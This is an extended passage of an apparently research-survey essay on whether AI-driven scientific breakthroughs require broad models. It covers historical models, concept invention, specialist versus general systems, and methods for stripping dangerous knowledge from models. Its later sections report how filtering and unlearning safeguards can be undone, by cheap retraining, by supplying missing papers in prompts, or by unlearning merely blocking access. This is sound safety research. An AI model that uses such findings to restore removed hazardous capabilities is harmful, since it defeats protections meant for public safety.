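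Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computing power. This helps separate the effects of the model's size from those of its training text's date. Talkie did about as well as its twin on language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The same comparison would help interpret tests of discovery. If the twin can't follow an explanation of relativity, we shouldn't expect Talkie to invent it.

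Larger historical models will be hard to build because there isn't enough old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Much of the text is also in poor condition. A model trained on the output of ordinary scanning software learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text typed out by people, although simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which a historical model's training text must exclude.

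Later knowledge also gets in when a library records the wrong date for a book or a modern editor adds an introduction to an old one. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* mentions that Hla's standard model had seen some text from after 1900, so he trained a stricter version. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such text, yet an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. When they trained talkie to hold a conversation, they also used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers, which gave talkie some modern habits.

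Leaks matter much more when a model succeeds than when it fails, because a leak could explain a success but not a failure. If a model produced the equations of general relativity, researchers would have to rule out that it had learned them from a single misdated lecture among the billions of sentences in its training data.

### New terms and new standards

A system that stays within the concepts it starts with sometimes cannot state the answer, however long it searches. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call this the vocabulary gap, the difficulty of inventing a new basic term and keeping it for later use. One of their examples is the concept of number. Five apples, seven chairs and three people look like unrelated scenes until someone has a word for number.

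They define a useful new term mathematically. Take a family of tasks and a system that can search only so much. Let length(f) be the length of the shortest solution the system can find for task f, or infinity if it finds none, and let length′(f) be the same after adding a new term π. The term is "generative" if it meets two conditions:

```
(i)   length(π) + sum of length′(f)  <  sum of length(f)
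(ii)  for some tasks, length(f) is infinite but length′(f) is not
```

The first condition means that the term saves more resources than it uses across the whole family of tasks. The second means that it makes some tasks feasible for the first time.

Suppose a system makes drawings by writing programs with three letters. F draws a line forward, R turns right by 90 degrees, and M jumps ahead without drawing. Each drawing has to end with the pen facing the way it started. One square takes eight letters, FRFRFRFR, two squares in a row take 17, and three take 26. If the system can try a billion programs, starting with the shortest, it will get through all those of up to 18 letters, so it will find one square and two squares, but not three.

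Adding the letter S for "square", which takes eight letters to define, shortens the three drawings to S, SMS and SMSMS. The two drawings that the system could already make took 25 letters in total and now take 12, including the definition. The drawing of three squares now takes five letters, and the system can find it in fewer than 1,400 attempts.

The two conditions don't quite fit together as Cao and Yang write them. If there was any task the system couldn't solve before, the right-hand side of the first condition is infinite. Any new term then meets that condition, however long its definition, provided the system can now solve every task. Counting only the tasks that were already solvable, as in the example, fixes this.

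A more serious limitation is that S is only an abbreviation, so the system could have written out three squares in full if it had searched long enough. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) argues that a fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits. For example, no combination of F, R and M can draw a line in red. The paper describes an ordinary AI task as a problem, a representation, an objective, a set of tools and an evaluator. People fix all five in advance, but in open-ended research any of them may be wrong, as Farr's choice of variables was in his study of cholera.

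Machines can already invent abbreviations, as does DreamCoder, a program that solves small programming tasks, looks for fragments that recur in its solutions, and adds them to a library that it uses for harder tasks. Cao and Yang regard this as a limited exception, because people supply both the tasks and the scoring. They say that no current system could look at apples and chairs and come up with the concept of number by itself, but they offer no experiment to show this. The small network that Liu and colleagues trained on orbits did develop a variable that behaved like force, but it had no way to name the variable or apply it to a new problem.

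### Who decides whether a concept is any good?

The drawing system also shows why new terms are hard to judge. If its only task were to draw one square, it should reject S, because defining and using S takes nine letters instead of eight. S saves letters only when someone asks for a second square. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap.

Nobody could have fairly scored the concept of entropy or the gene when it was new, because its value came largely from theories and experiments that the concept itself made possible. This differs from the ordinary delay of a drug trial, which may take years but has a measure of success that everyone knows in advance. A system that keeps only what improves its current score would discard new concepts like these.

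People can't predict that far ahead either. Science still advances because many researchers follow different hunches, and later researchers keep whatever turns out to be useful. Cao and Yang suggest that AI may need something similar, with many systems exploring at once and a memory for concepts that look useless at first. So the verifier gap is a problem for any single researcher and does not by itself distinguish machines from people. In mathematics, AI might close it more easily than people can, because a fast prover could try a new definition on thousands of known theorems and count how many proofs get shorter, which no person has time to do.

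The sociologist of science Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that new scientific language develops among people who work together on unforeseen problems, and that an AI system outside such a community can never make a genuine discovery. He accepts that computers can find things people can't when the data are clean or the rules are fixed. To show how this differs from genuine discovery, he cites BACON, an early program whose makers said it had rediscovered Kepler's laws. BACON worked on data that already fitted the laws, so people had already separated the planets' motion from the noise.

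Collins is right that a new term has to catch on with other people before it can change a field, which is a reason to expect machine-made concepts to spread slowly. But that doesn't mean a machine can't propose one. Mathematicians already read, simplify and reuse proofs that models write.

### Did Einstein recombine too?

Litt's doubt that new techniques can be separated from combinations of known ones applies to physics too, since general relativity recombined many existing ideas. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein had settled on by 1913, several of which adapted existing physics. The tensor that describes energy and momentum came from Max von Laue. The equation for the gravitational field generalised one that physicists already used for Newton's theory. Einstein turned to Grossmann for the mathematics of curved space, which geometers had worked out decades before. Even the equivalence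 principle, the most original item on the list, reinterpreted a fact that Newton had tested with pendulums.

General relativity is still a breakthrough, because it let physicists ask how space itself changes over time, a question they could not pose within Newton's theory.

According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, calls the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions on the way to the answer and did not simply try every possibility. He adds that the model was still bringing together ideas from the mathematical literature, and that this was not a leap like Einstein's. His judgement deserves some weight because he has also reported a shortcoming of AI, as one of the researchers who found that a network could predict orbits without relying on Newton's laws. But it is one person's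 reading of one proof. A better measure would be how much the new abstractions shorten other proofs, as in Cao and Yang's first condition.

### Judging which questions matter

Max Planck had a formula for the radiation from hot objects that agreed well with experiment, but he kept asking why it worked and concluded that energy comes in fixed amounts. 张 uses this story to argue that AI is getting better at finding patterns but is still poor at judging what is worth persisting with.

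Few studies have measured this ability directly. The most relevant result is probably METR's, in which staff found none of the models' proposed AI tests useful. Cao and Yang also cite studies in which language models' research ideas were narrower than people's and mostly combined existing ideas. Neither result shows how well a model would choose among important questions it had not invented.

Working researchers also report that people still choose the question. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026), a historian, describes trying the latest models on problems such as tracing alchemical knowledge and decoding seventeenth-century letters. He expects such work to produce numerous advances, but finds that models do best when experts have already picked out the problems and when a solution can be clearly right or wrong. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, similarly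 observes that the scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. These reports are biased, though. People choose the question partly because they want answers to their own questions, so models have had few chances to show how well they would choose.

Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist, writes in *The Industrialization of Research* that supervisors pass on to their students a sense of which questions are worth asking, and he believes that nobody can fully write it down. If he is right, this sense would be hard to learn from text. He may be partly right, but scientists do write down a good deal, including why they chose a problem, what referees thought of it and what came of it years later. A model could learn from that record, and developers could use it as a training signal.

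Researchers could also use the record for a cutoff test on a large model whose training text ended two years ago, so they would not need a small historical model. They could give the model a list of questions that were open at the time and ask which would lead to the most further work. This would give hundreds of answers to score instead of one all-or-nothing discovery. The scores would partly reflect fashion, since questions that get more attention also produce more results. The test would also leave out the most important choices, because the list could not include questions that nobody had thought of two years ago.

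## Whether breakthroughs need broad ability

A mathematician can have superb judgement about which questions matter in knot theory and know no chemistry. So AI systems' trouble with new concepts and good questions doesn't show that they need to know many subjects or do many kinds of work. Some people argue that breakthroughs do require this breadth, because they join distant fields or because hard research takes general planning skill. Others reply that human experts are narrow too, and that many specialised systems could divide the research between them.

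### Joining distant fields

The unit distance proof applied algebraic number theory to points in a plane, and Co-Scientist found a possible treatment for liver scarring among cancer drugs. If breakthroughs usually depend on connections like these, a system that knows only one of the two fields will miss them.

A toy example shows how steeply the chance of a breakthrough can rise with breadth. Suppose there are 20 fields and each breakthrough needs three of them, picked at random, which gives 1,140 possible sets. A model trained on five fields covers 10 of those sets, or 0.9%. A model trained on ten fields covers 120, or 10.5%, so doubling the number of fields makes success 12 times as likely. Even a model trained on 19 of the 20 fields would miss 15% of the breakthroughs.

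Real discoveries tend to draw on related fields. The Riemann proof uses much of modern number theory but no biology. Suppose instead that the 20 fields form four groups of five, and that 80% of breakthroughs need three fields from the same group, spread evenly over the groups. If the other 20% still need three fields chosen at random, a model trained on one group covers 20% of all breakthroughs, and four models, one for each group, together cover 81%. Both fields in the unit distance proof belong to mathematics, so a model trained only on mathematics could have learned both.

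The remaining fifth may matter disproportionately, since people have already searched hardest for connections between neighbouring fields. Nobody has measured how often breakthroughs cross the larger boundaries, so we can't tell from the toy example how broad a model has to be.

It also assumes that a system which knows the right fields will see the connection, but people often don't. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak, who asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. The participants had already read about a general who could not send his whole army down any one mined road to a fortress, so he sent small groups down many roads at once. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the answer when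 nobody told them that the story was relevant. In another, where the researchers told people to use the story, 76% found all or part of the answer.

### Planning and problem-solving

Yudkowsky's argument for breadth concerns skills more than knowledge. In September 2021 he and Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, debated whether developers could build an AI that was brilliant at science but poor at pursuing goals in the world. Ngo thought it might be possible. Yudkowsky compared it to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Even if nobody trains the system on blue cars, almost everything it learns about driving red ones works for blue ones too.

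On this view, science uses the same abilities as many other activities. A scientist has to come up with hypotheses about the real world and then search for an experiment whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. In a simple case, the scientist might release a planet from rest to tell gravity from a spring-like force. Searching for an experiment is a form of planning, because the scientist chooses an action for its consequences, and a system that can plan well in a laboratory may be able to do so elsewhere.

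Yudkowsky made a partial exception for mathematics. He thought a system might prove a very hard theorem by memorising a huge number of fairly shallow patterns and searching through combinations of them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He also accepted that interpreting data from experiments the AI had no part in would take less of this machinery than running new ones.

Ngo replied that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, but had optimised them for getting their way among other people. An AI trained mainly on science could be the reverse. He suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might interpret data very well but lose track of its aims over a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered that, as he remembered it, an earlier language model had trained on passages of about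 380 tokens and then handled passages of 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising.

In a later discussion of the subject with Ngo, Yudkowsky listed some of the steps he thought inventing something on the scale of nanotechnology would take. They included throwing away generalisations that had guided earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He said AlphaFold lacks both the necessary concepts and the machinery to invent them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to find increasingly clever ways to make narrow systems do more of the work. He also predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly".

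The record since then doesn't clearly favour either of them. Mathematics has moved faster than most experimental science, as both had thought likely. The most impressive proofs came from general-purpose models that can also write software and work through long plans, and Yudkowsky would expect those skills to arrive together. But developers deliberately trained the models in all of them, which makes this weaker evidence for his view. Research agents also handle the engineering of an experiment much better than they judge its results, so an AI can have some of the skills that make up science without the others, at least for a while.

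### Concepts in routine research

Perhaps people could supply the breakthroughs and leave routine research to narrow systems. This is harder because routine research often needs conceptual work too.

In one example, two experiments measure how fast nerve cells reabsorb a signalling chemical after releasing it. One gives about one millisecond and the other about ten, and repeating them gives the same two numbers. A good explanation is that the faster experiment timed how long the chemical took to leave the gap between the cells. The experimenters had assumed that leaving the gap and being reabsorbed were the same event, and probably never wrote the assumption down. A researcher who trusted only repeatable results might settle for a worse explanation, that biology is messy and the answer depends on the method.

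An AI system that can't notice such a mistake will do poor routine science, so companies have a commercial reason to train for this skill. The training should be manageable for faults the system reports, since a further experiment can test a proposed explanation. But if the system reviews a paper and finds nothing wrong, a developer has no easy way to tell whether it missed something.

This argument shows less about breadth than it may seem to. Catching the error takes a good understanding of nerve cells and a willingness to doubt the question as stated, but no knowledge of law or computer security. A narrow system might catch it if its users let it question its own measurements, and a broad one would miss it if its users told it to accept them.

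### The narrowness of experts

Kilov defends narrowness by arguing that human experts mostly rely on enormous stores of patterns from a single domain, even though they seem to apply deep principles to whatever comes up. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a *Where's Waldo?* picture. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

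Kilov accounts for creative breakthroughs by variation and selection. On this theory, scientists produce many ideas without reliably knowing which are good, and a few turn out to be. Those who seem to have a gift for unifying principles may just have been lucky several times. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about 200 of them will get 15 or more heads. (Kilov puts the number at ten, which undersells the point.)

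There is good evidence that expertise is narrow, but it applies better to ordinary research than to breakthroughs. Kilov accepts that a few principles do carry across fields, such as the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound, and these are the cases that matter here. Some of the studies even suggest that narrow expertise gets in the way when the rules change, as they do in a conceptual breakthrough. When researchers changed the rules of bridge arbitrarily, the better players found it harder to adapt, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

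Human specialists aren't narrow in the way AlphaFold is, either. A neurologist who misreads a heart scan can still plan a study, argue with a colleague and read a paper about statistics. The experiments show that specialised skill transfers poorly, but not what a specialist could do without the general abilities that every adult has.

### A team of specialists

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a way to get very broad capability without any single system having all of it. Most AI products already provide a service, such as translation or image recognition. Drexler expects developers to automate more and more research and development tasks, including those involved in building AI. Some services would then build new ones by interpreting a request, suggesting designs, testing the result and improving it after feedback. Each new service would do only the job it was built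 for. In biomedical research, many different systems would each handle part of the work, and others would coordinate them.

Such a team is as broad as the range of problems it can solve, even though each member's training, objective and tools are narrow. Drexler calls this kind of team general intelligence in his subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. Kilov likewise argues that an "archipelago of experts", with millions of isolated specialists, would count as general intelligence.

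The hard part of using specialists to make conceptual breakthroughs is coordinating them. In the random version of the toy example, four specialists with five fields each would cover all 20 fields, but only 3.5% of breakthroughs would have all three relevant fields covered by the same specialist. For the rest, someone has to notice that a question in one field has an answer in another, and restate the question so that a specialist in the second field can work on it. In the unit distance problem, that restatement was probably a large part of the discovery.

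A coordinator could replace some of this insight with exhaustive search. It could ask the specialists for 100 attempts at each of the 1,140 sets of three fields, and Lean could check the resulting 114,000 proofs. The tumour experiment suggests that this might work, because people did much better once someone told them which story to use, and a coordinator can give such hints without understanding them. Most of its hints would be useless, though, and in biology each attempt might take weeks of laboratory work. When checking is this slow, the coordinator needs to know enough about every field to guess which combinations are promising, so the system still needs breadth even if the specialists are narrow.

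Drexler wrote that new search spaces and fundamental innovations would depend on human insight "for some time to come". Battleday and Gershman call this part of research the hard problem, so Drexler's account of services explains how to divide up research more fully than it explains where the concepts come from.

Existing AI research teams don't test well whether a team of narrow specialists could make conceptual breakthroughs. Co-Scientist's agents all run on Gemini, a general-purpose model. The work on Kakeya sets came closer to a team of specialists by combining AlphaEvolve, Deep Think and AlphaProof, but AlphaEvolve and Deep Think rely on general-purpose models, and mathematicians coordinated the three systems.

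### Specialised models against general ones

The most direct evidence should come from testing specialised and general models on the same scientific task. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science. The models had to work out what a scientist can conclude from spectra, microscope images and other results. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

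Older tests support the same conclusion. In *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), general-purpose models from large companies mostly beat science-specialised ones, by a wider margin on logical reasoning than on scientific knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if extra science training teaches a model facts but not how to reason with them.

However, the models differ in much more than specialisation. All four specialists in Han and colleagues' test come from the Intern family, while the general group includes the flagship models of the richest AI companies. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) warns about the same problem in its own comparison, because nobody had made astronomy versions of the strongest general models.

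*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) controls for the starting model by comparing science-tuned models with the general models they were made from. The science-tuned group scored worse on several measures, including one of factual accuracy, but on another measure the extra training helped in six of seven pairs. Some of the tuned models also declined to answer more often. Specialisation looks much less harmful in these paired comparisons than it does in model rankings.

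*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reaches the opposite conclusion from Han and colleagues. It reports that smaller specialised models often outperform huge general ones, and attributes this to "semantic dilution", meaning that general models use much of their capacity on web text and casual conversation. Both findings could be true, but for different tasks. A small model can do very well when the task is fixed and the data are plentiful, and it costs less to run. The questions from Han and colleagues vary too much to count as a fixed task.

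Research on proteins shows some strengths and limits of both narrow and general models. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes models trained only on protein sequences. The models grouped amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water, without being given this chemistry. They could also predict the effects of mutations, and they helped researchers improve antibodies without training for that purpose. Training on narrow data can therefore make a model useful well beyond its original task, provided the new task is still about proteins. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) found that leading chatbot-style models could identify parts of proteins and predict their activity far better than chance. However, their wrong answers were worded as confidently as their correct ones, and the study did not compare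 them with specialised tools.

Like the tests of AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist, these studies don't isolate the effect of broad training. A science-specialised language model is usually a general one trained further on science, so its training is about as broad as that of the models it is compared with. Measuring what breadth contributes would require training several models with the same computing power, leaving different subjects out of each, and comparing them on research in a subject they all share.

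### Does one skill bring others with it?

If Yudkowsky is right that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, then training a model on one kind of hard problem should improve it on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two medium-sized language models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

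Earlier studies found equally mixed results. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that the gains carried over to other subjects for only some of the models. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training made models better at puzzles but often worse at writing code.

One reason may be that subjects require different kinds of reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) sorted the steps in models' solutions by type and measured how much the mixture differed between subjects, with zero meaning identical. Mathematics and code differed by 0.18, little more than the average difference of 0.15 between two sets of mathematics problems. Code and questions that depend heavily on knowledge, such as those about medicine, differed by 0.69. The poor coding results show, however, that similar reasoning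 doesn't guarantee transfer.

What a model learned before reinforcement learning also matters. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the reinforcement learning used other subjects. They mostly improved at logic puzzles, simulations and tables only when they practised on them directly. The study's explanation is that the models had already learned a great deal of mathematics, code and science from the broad range of text they were first trained on, and practice of almost any kind helped them use it.

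Narrow practice may hurt discovery in particular. Cheng and colleagues also counted how many problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. After mathematics training, models usually did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics itself. That would make them less useful to a researcher with an automatic checker, because the checker can find one correct answer among a thousand wrong ones.

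This may happen because Qwen uses fewer strategies after training. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But training sometimes expanded what the model could do. On BoxNet, a task Qwen had rarely solved before, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. And 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though some of those strategies might have turned up in a larger sample.

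These experiments show that skills are only partly separable. They provide little evidence about a system trained narrowly from the start, because every model in them had first learned from broad text. They also used much less training than the leading companies do.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test for AI models) tend to do well on others, as we would expect if research drew on one general ability. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories.

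Statisticians often summarise such data by looking for a single hidden factor that explains as much of the variation as possible. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Benchmark scores can share a common factor without depending on a common ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models have more computing power, better data and better training methods, so they tend to beat older ones at everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for this effect in 96 versions of recent models that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and a model's release date predicted about half of the differences in that factor. When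 Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell to about 60%, a large drop that still left most of the pattern in place.

Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark from the others. Three factors predicted scores slightly better than one, though the advantage depended on the statistical method. Some differences between models are therefore specific to certain skills. For example, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the next pattern in the data, after the general factor, was a tendency to be good at working as an agent but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that showed it most were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025.

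Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. There may be one deep ability that improves everything, or many separate abilities that companies work on at the same time because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. Claude's profile is weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. However, Claude has since done rather well at mathematics.

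*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor has been breaking up. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after companies introduced models trained to reason at length. The 64% figure comes from four models, and the larger studies by Zhu and others still find a strong general factor, so the decline may be due to the small sample.

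A more basic limitation is that all these correlations come from general-purpose models. AlphaFold can't take a law exam or write software, so it isn't in the data, and including it would weaken the correlations considerably. Benchmark scores can show that companies' general models improve in all areas, but not that a system has to be good at everything to be good at one science.

### Breadth in training and breadth in use

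A system can learn from many subjects and still do only one job. Drexler gives the example of translation. Knowing some engineering or history helps a person translate an engineering manual or a history book, and an AI translator could draw on vast knowledge of both subjects while still only translating text.

*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a mathematical version. The system uses general-purpose models with no extra training, but their only job is to fill gaps in Lean proofs, an assignment about as narrow as AlphaProof's. Separate agents plan, check and write the code, and the system revises plans that fail. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and 10 of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. The best earlier open-source system had solved 8 of the 23.

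The argument from distant fields supports only breadth of training. To connect two fields, a system needs to know both, or at least know enough to understand papers it looks up, but it doesn't need to be able to act in both. The general models' lead on science tests and the finding that practice helps most in subjects a model has already read about also suggest, at most, that a research model should learn from a wide range of text.

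Conceptual work within routine research requires some breadth in how a system is used. The system must be free to say that an experiment measured the wrong thing, even if that goes beyond the user's question, though it can do so without leaving its field.

Only the argument from planning implies that a research system must both have and use broadly useful abilities. If making a breakthrough means pursuing a goal through months of failed experiments, a system that does it alone needs persistence, planning and a good model of its surroundings, all of which are useful far outside science. Ngo's answer was to keep each stretch of work short so that people could choose the next step, as Alpöge did in the early stages of the Riemann proof. Research would then be slower and would still need people with good ideas.

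Giving a broadly trained model a narrow task doesn't remove its other abilities, so the models underlying MerLean-Prover are still as broad as they were before. Yudkowsky made this point about a car-driving AI that never happens to drive a blue car, saying "if blue cars are fire, you sure are playing with that fire."

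## Making a broad model narrow

If an AI system has to be broad to learn science, its developer could still try to take away the dangerous abilities. The developer could leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, remove them from the finished model, or keep the model intact but limit what people can do with it. A method is useful for research only if the dangerous abilities are hard to restore and the model can still do closely related science.

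### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer uses a program to score each document for how closely it relates to an unwanted subject, deletes every document above some threshold, and trains a new model on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a simple filter that deleted documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed about 8% of the collection, and they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a small language model to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

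A harmless article can contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from amino-acid sequences.

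| | Removed | Ability in that subject | Nearby science | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | At chance on the harder of two test formats | No notable loss in school and college biology | No notable loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Text about weapons | 33.7% fell to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25% | No significant loss in chemistry and biology | No significant loss |
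| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | About chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | No noticeable loss |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Correlation with the measured effects of mutations fell by 0.12 | No loss on non-viral proteins | Not tested |

The Anthropic filter reduced the model's accuracy above chance by only a third (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Stricter thresholds reduced it further, but they also began to lower the model's performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

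Filtering works better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. The protein models are more relevant to narrow AI scientists. When Maiwald and colleagues scaled these models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. A specialised system can therefore lose one branch of its subject and still improve at the others as it grows.

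The lost ability is not hard to restore for someone who has a copy of the model and the right data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance by training it on the missing sequences, using about $80 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added later. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this protection would take less than $100 of computing. Collecting the text may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless substitute that, together with its tests, had cost its makers over $200,000.

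*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made restoration harder by combining filtering with training steps that deliberately worsened the model's predictions of medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge of the one-billion-parameter model would take more than 20 times as much text as it would after filtering alone.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. This is a problem for research agents such as Robin, which are useful largely because they can learn from papers they have just read. O'Brien has since warned that companies are wrongly treating filtering as a robust solution. But if a model stays on a company's own servers, this weakness could be useful, because the company could supply the missing information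 only to scientists it trusts.

Companies reveal little about how they filter training data. Fortune (2025) cites one exception, OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for a model it released for download.

All four experiments removed a subject, but some dangerous abilities don't belong to a single subject. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Virology has its own papers and vocabulary, so a program can identify text about it. The skills that hackers share with researchers are harder to filter out, and there is no distinct set of documents to remove for the ability to plan.

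### Unlearning after training

Training a new model for every filter is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished one. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model a little further on two sets of text. It pushes the network's internal activity towards a random pattern on the unwanted text and keeps the activity close to what it was before on the other set.

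Standard tests usually show little loss of general ability after unlearning. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for losses that these tests might miss. They took keywords from the unwanted text and used them to write harmless questions. If an unwanted passage explained how to mix a dangerous substance, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Unlearned models gave incomplete or meaningless answers to as many as 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them.

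Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to find questions on unrelated topics that the unlearned model could not answer. The unlearned model failed on up to 98.7% of these, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because they had selected the questions for causing failures. The 75.2% figure is more worrying because they wrote those questions without looking at how any particular model would respond. When they trained the models to fill the gaps, new gaps appeared elsewhere.

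*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several newer benchmarks on which standard unlearning methods had difficulty suppressing hazardous answers without harming closely related, benign expertise. This harm would most affect an AI scientist working near the removed subject.

Unlearning is also easy to reverse. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU. Unlearning seems mostly to block access to knowledge the model still has.

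### Removable compartments

A developer can make knowledge easier to remove by deciding in advance where the network will store it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for biology and trained the whole network on Wikipedia. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For articles labelled as other subjects, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero to remove the biology knowledge.

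At the same level of general ability, this removed biology more thoroughly than filtering did. It even worked on some unlabelled articles, because the network tended to store their content in the reserved part anyway. It needed 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio. It has a separate compartment for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. The developer can switch each compartment on or off, so a single training run gives 16 models. A vetted laboratory could use a model with virology, and everyone else one without it. Removing a compartment did not reduce general performance in models of up to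 5 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that performance also held up with 20 compartments, though only in a small model trained on children's stories.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and it measured GRAM's effects only by how well the test models predicted text. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

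### Pruning and distillation

Pruning and distillation keep one skill and let the rest go, unlike filtering and unlearning, which remove one subject and try to keep everything else. In pruning, a developer deletes the parts of a network that matter least for the chosen skill, then trains the remainder on that skill to repair the damage. In distillation, the developer trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's output on the chosen task.

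Both methods assume that somebody has already trained the large network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked whether one can skip that step and train a network on the narrow skill alone. They used artificial tasks in which a network takes a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. The network had to learn from examples which positions mattered. Each of four simple tasks used its own group of four positions out of 64. A fifth task combined all four groups, so the answer depended on 16 positions.

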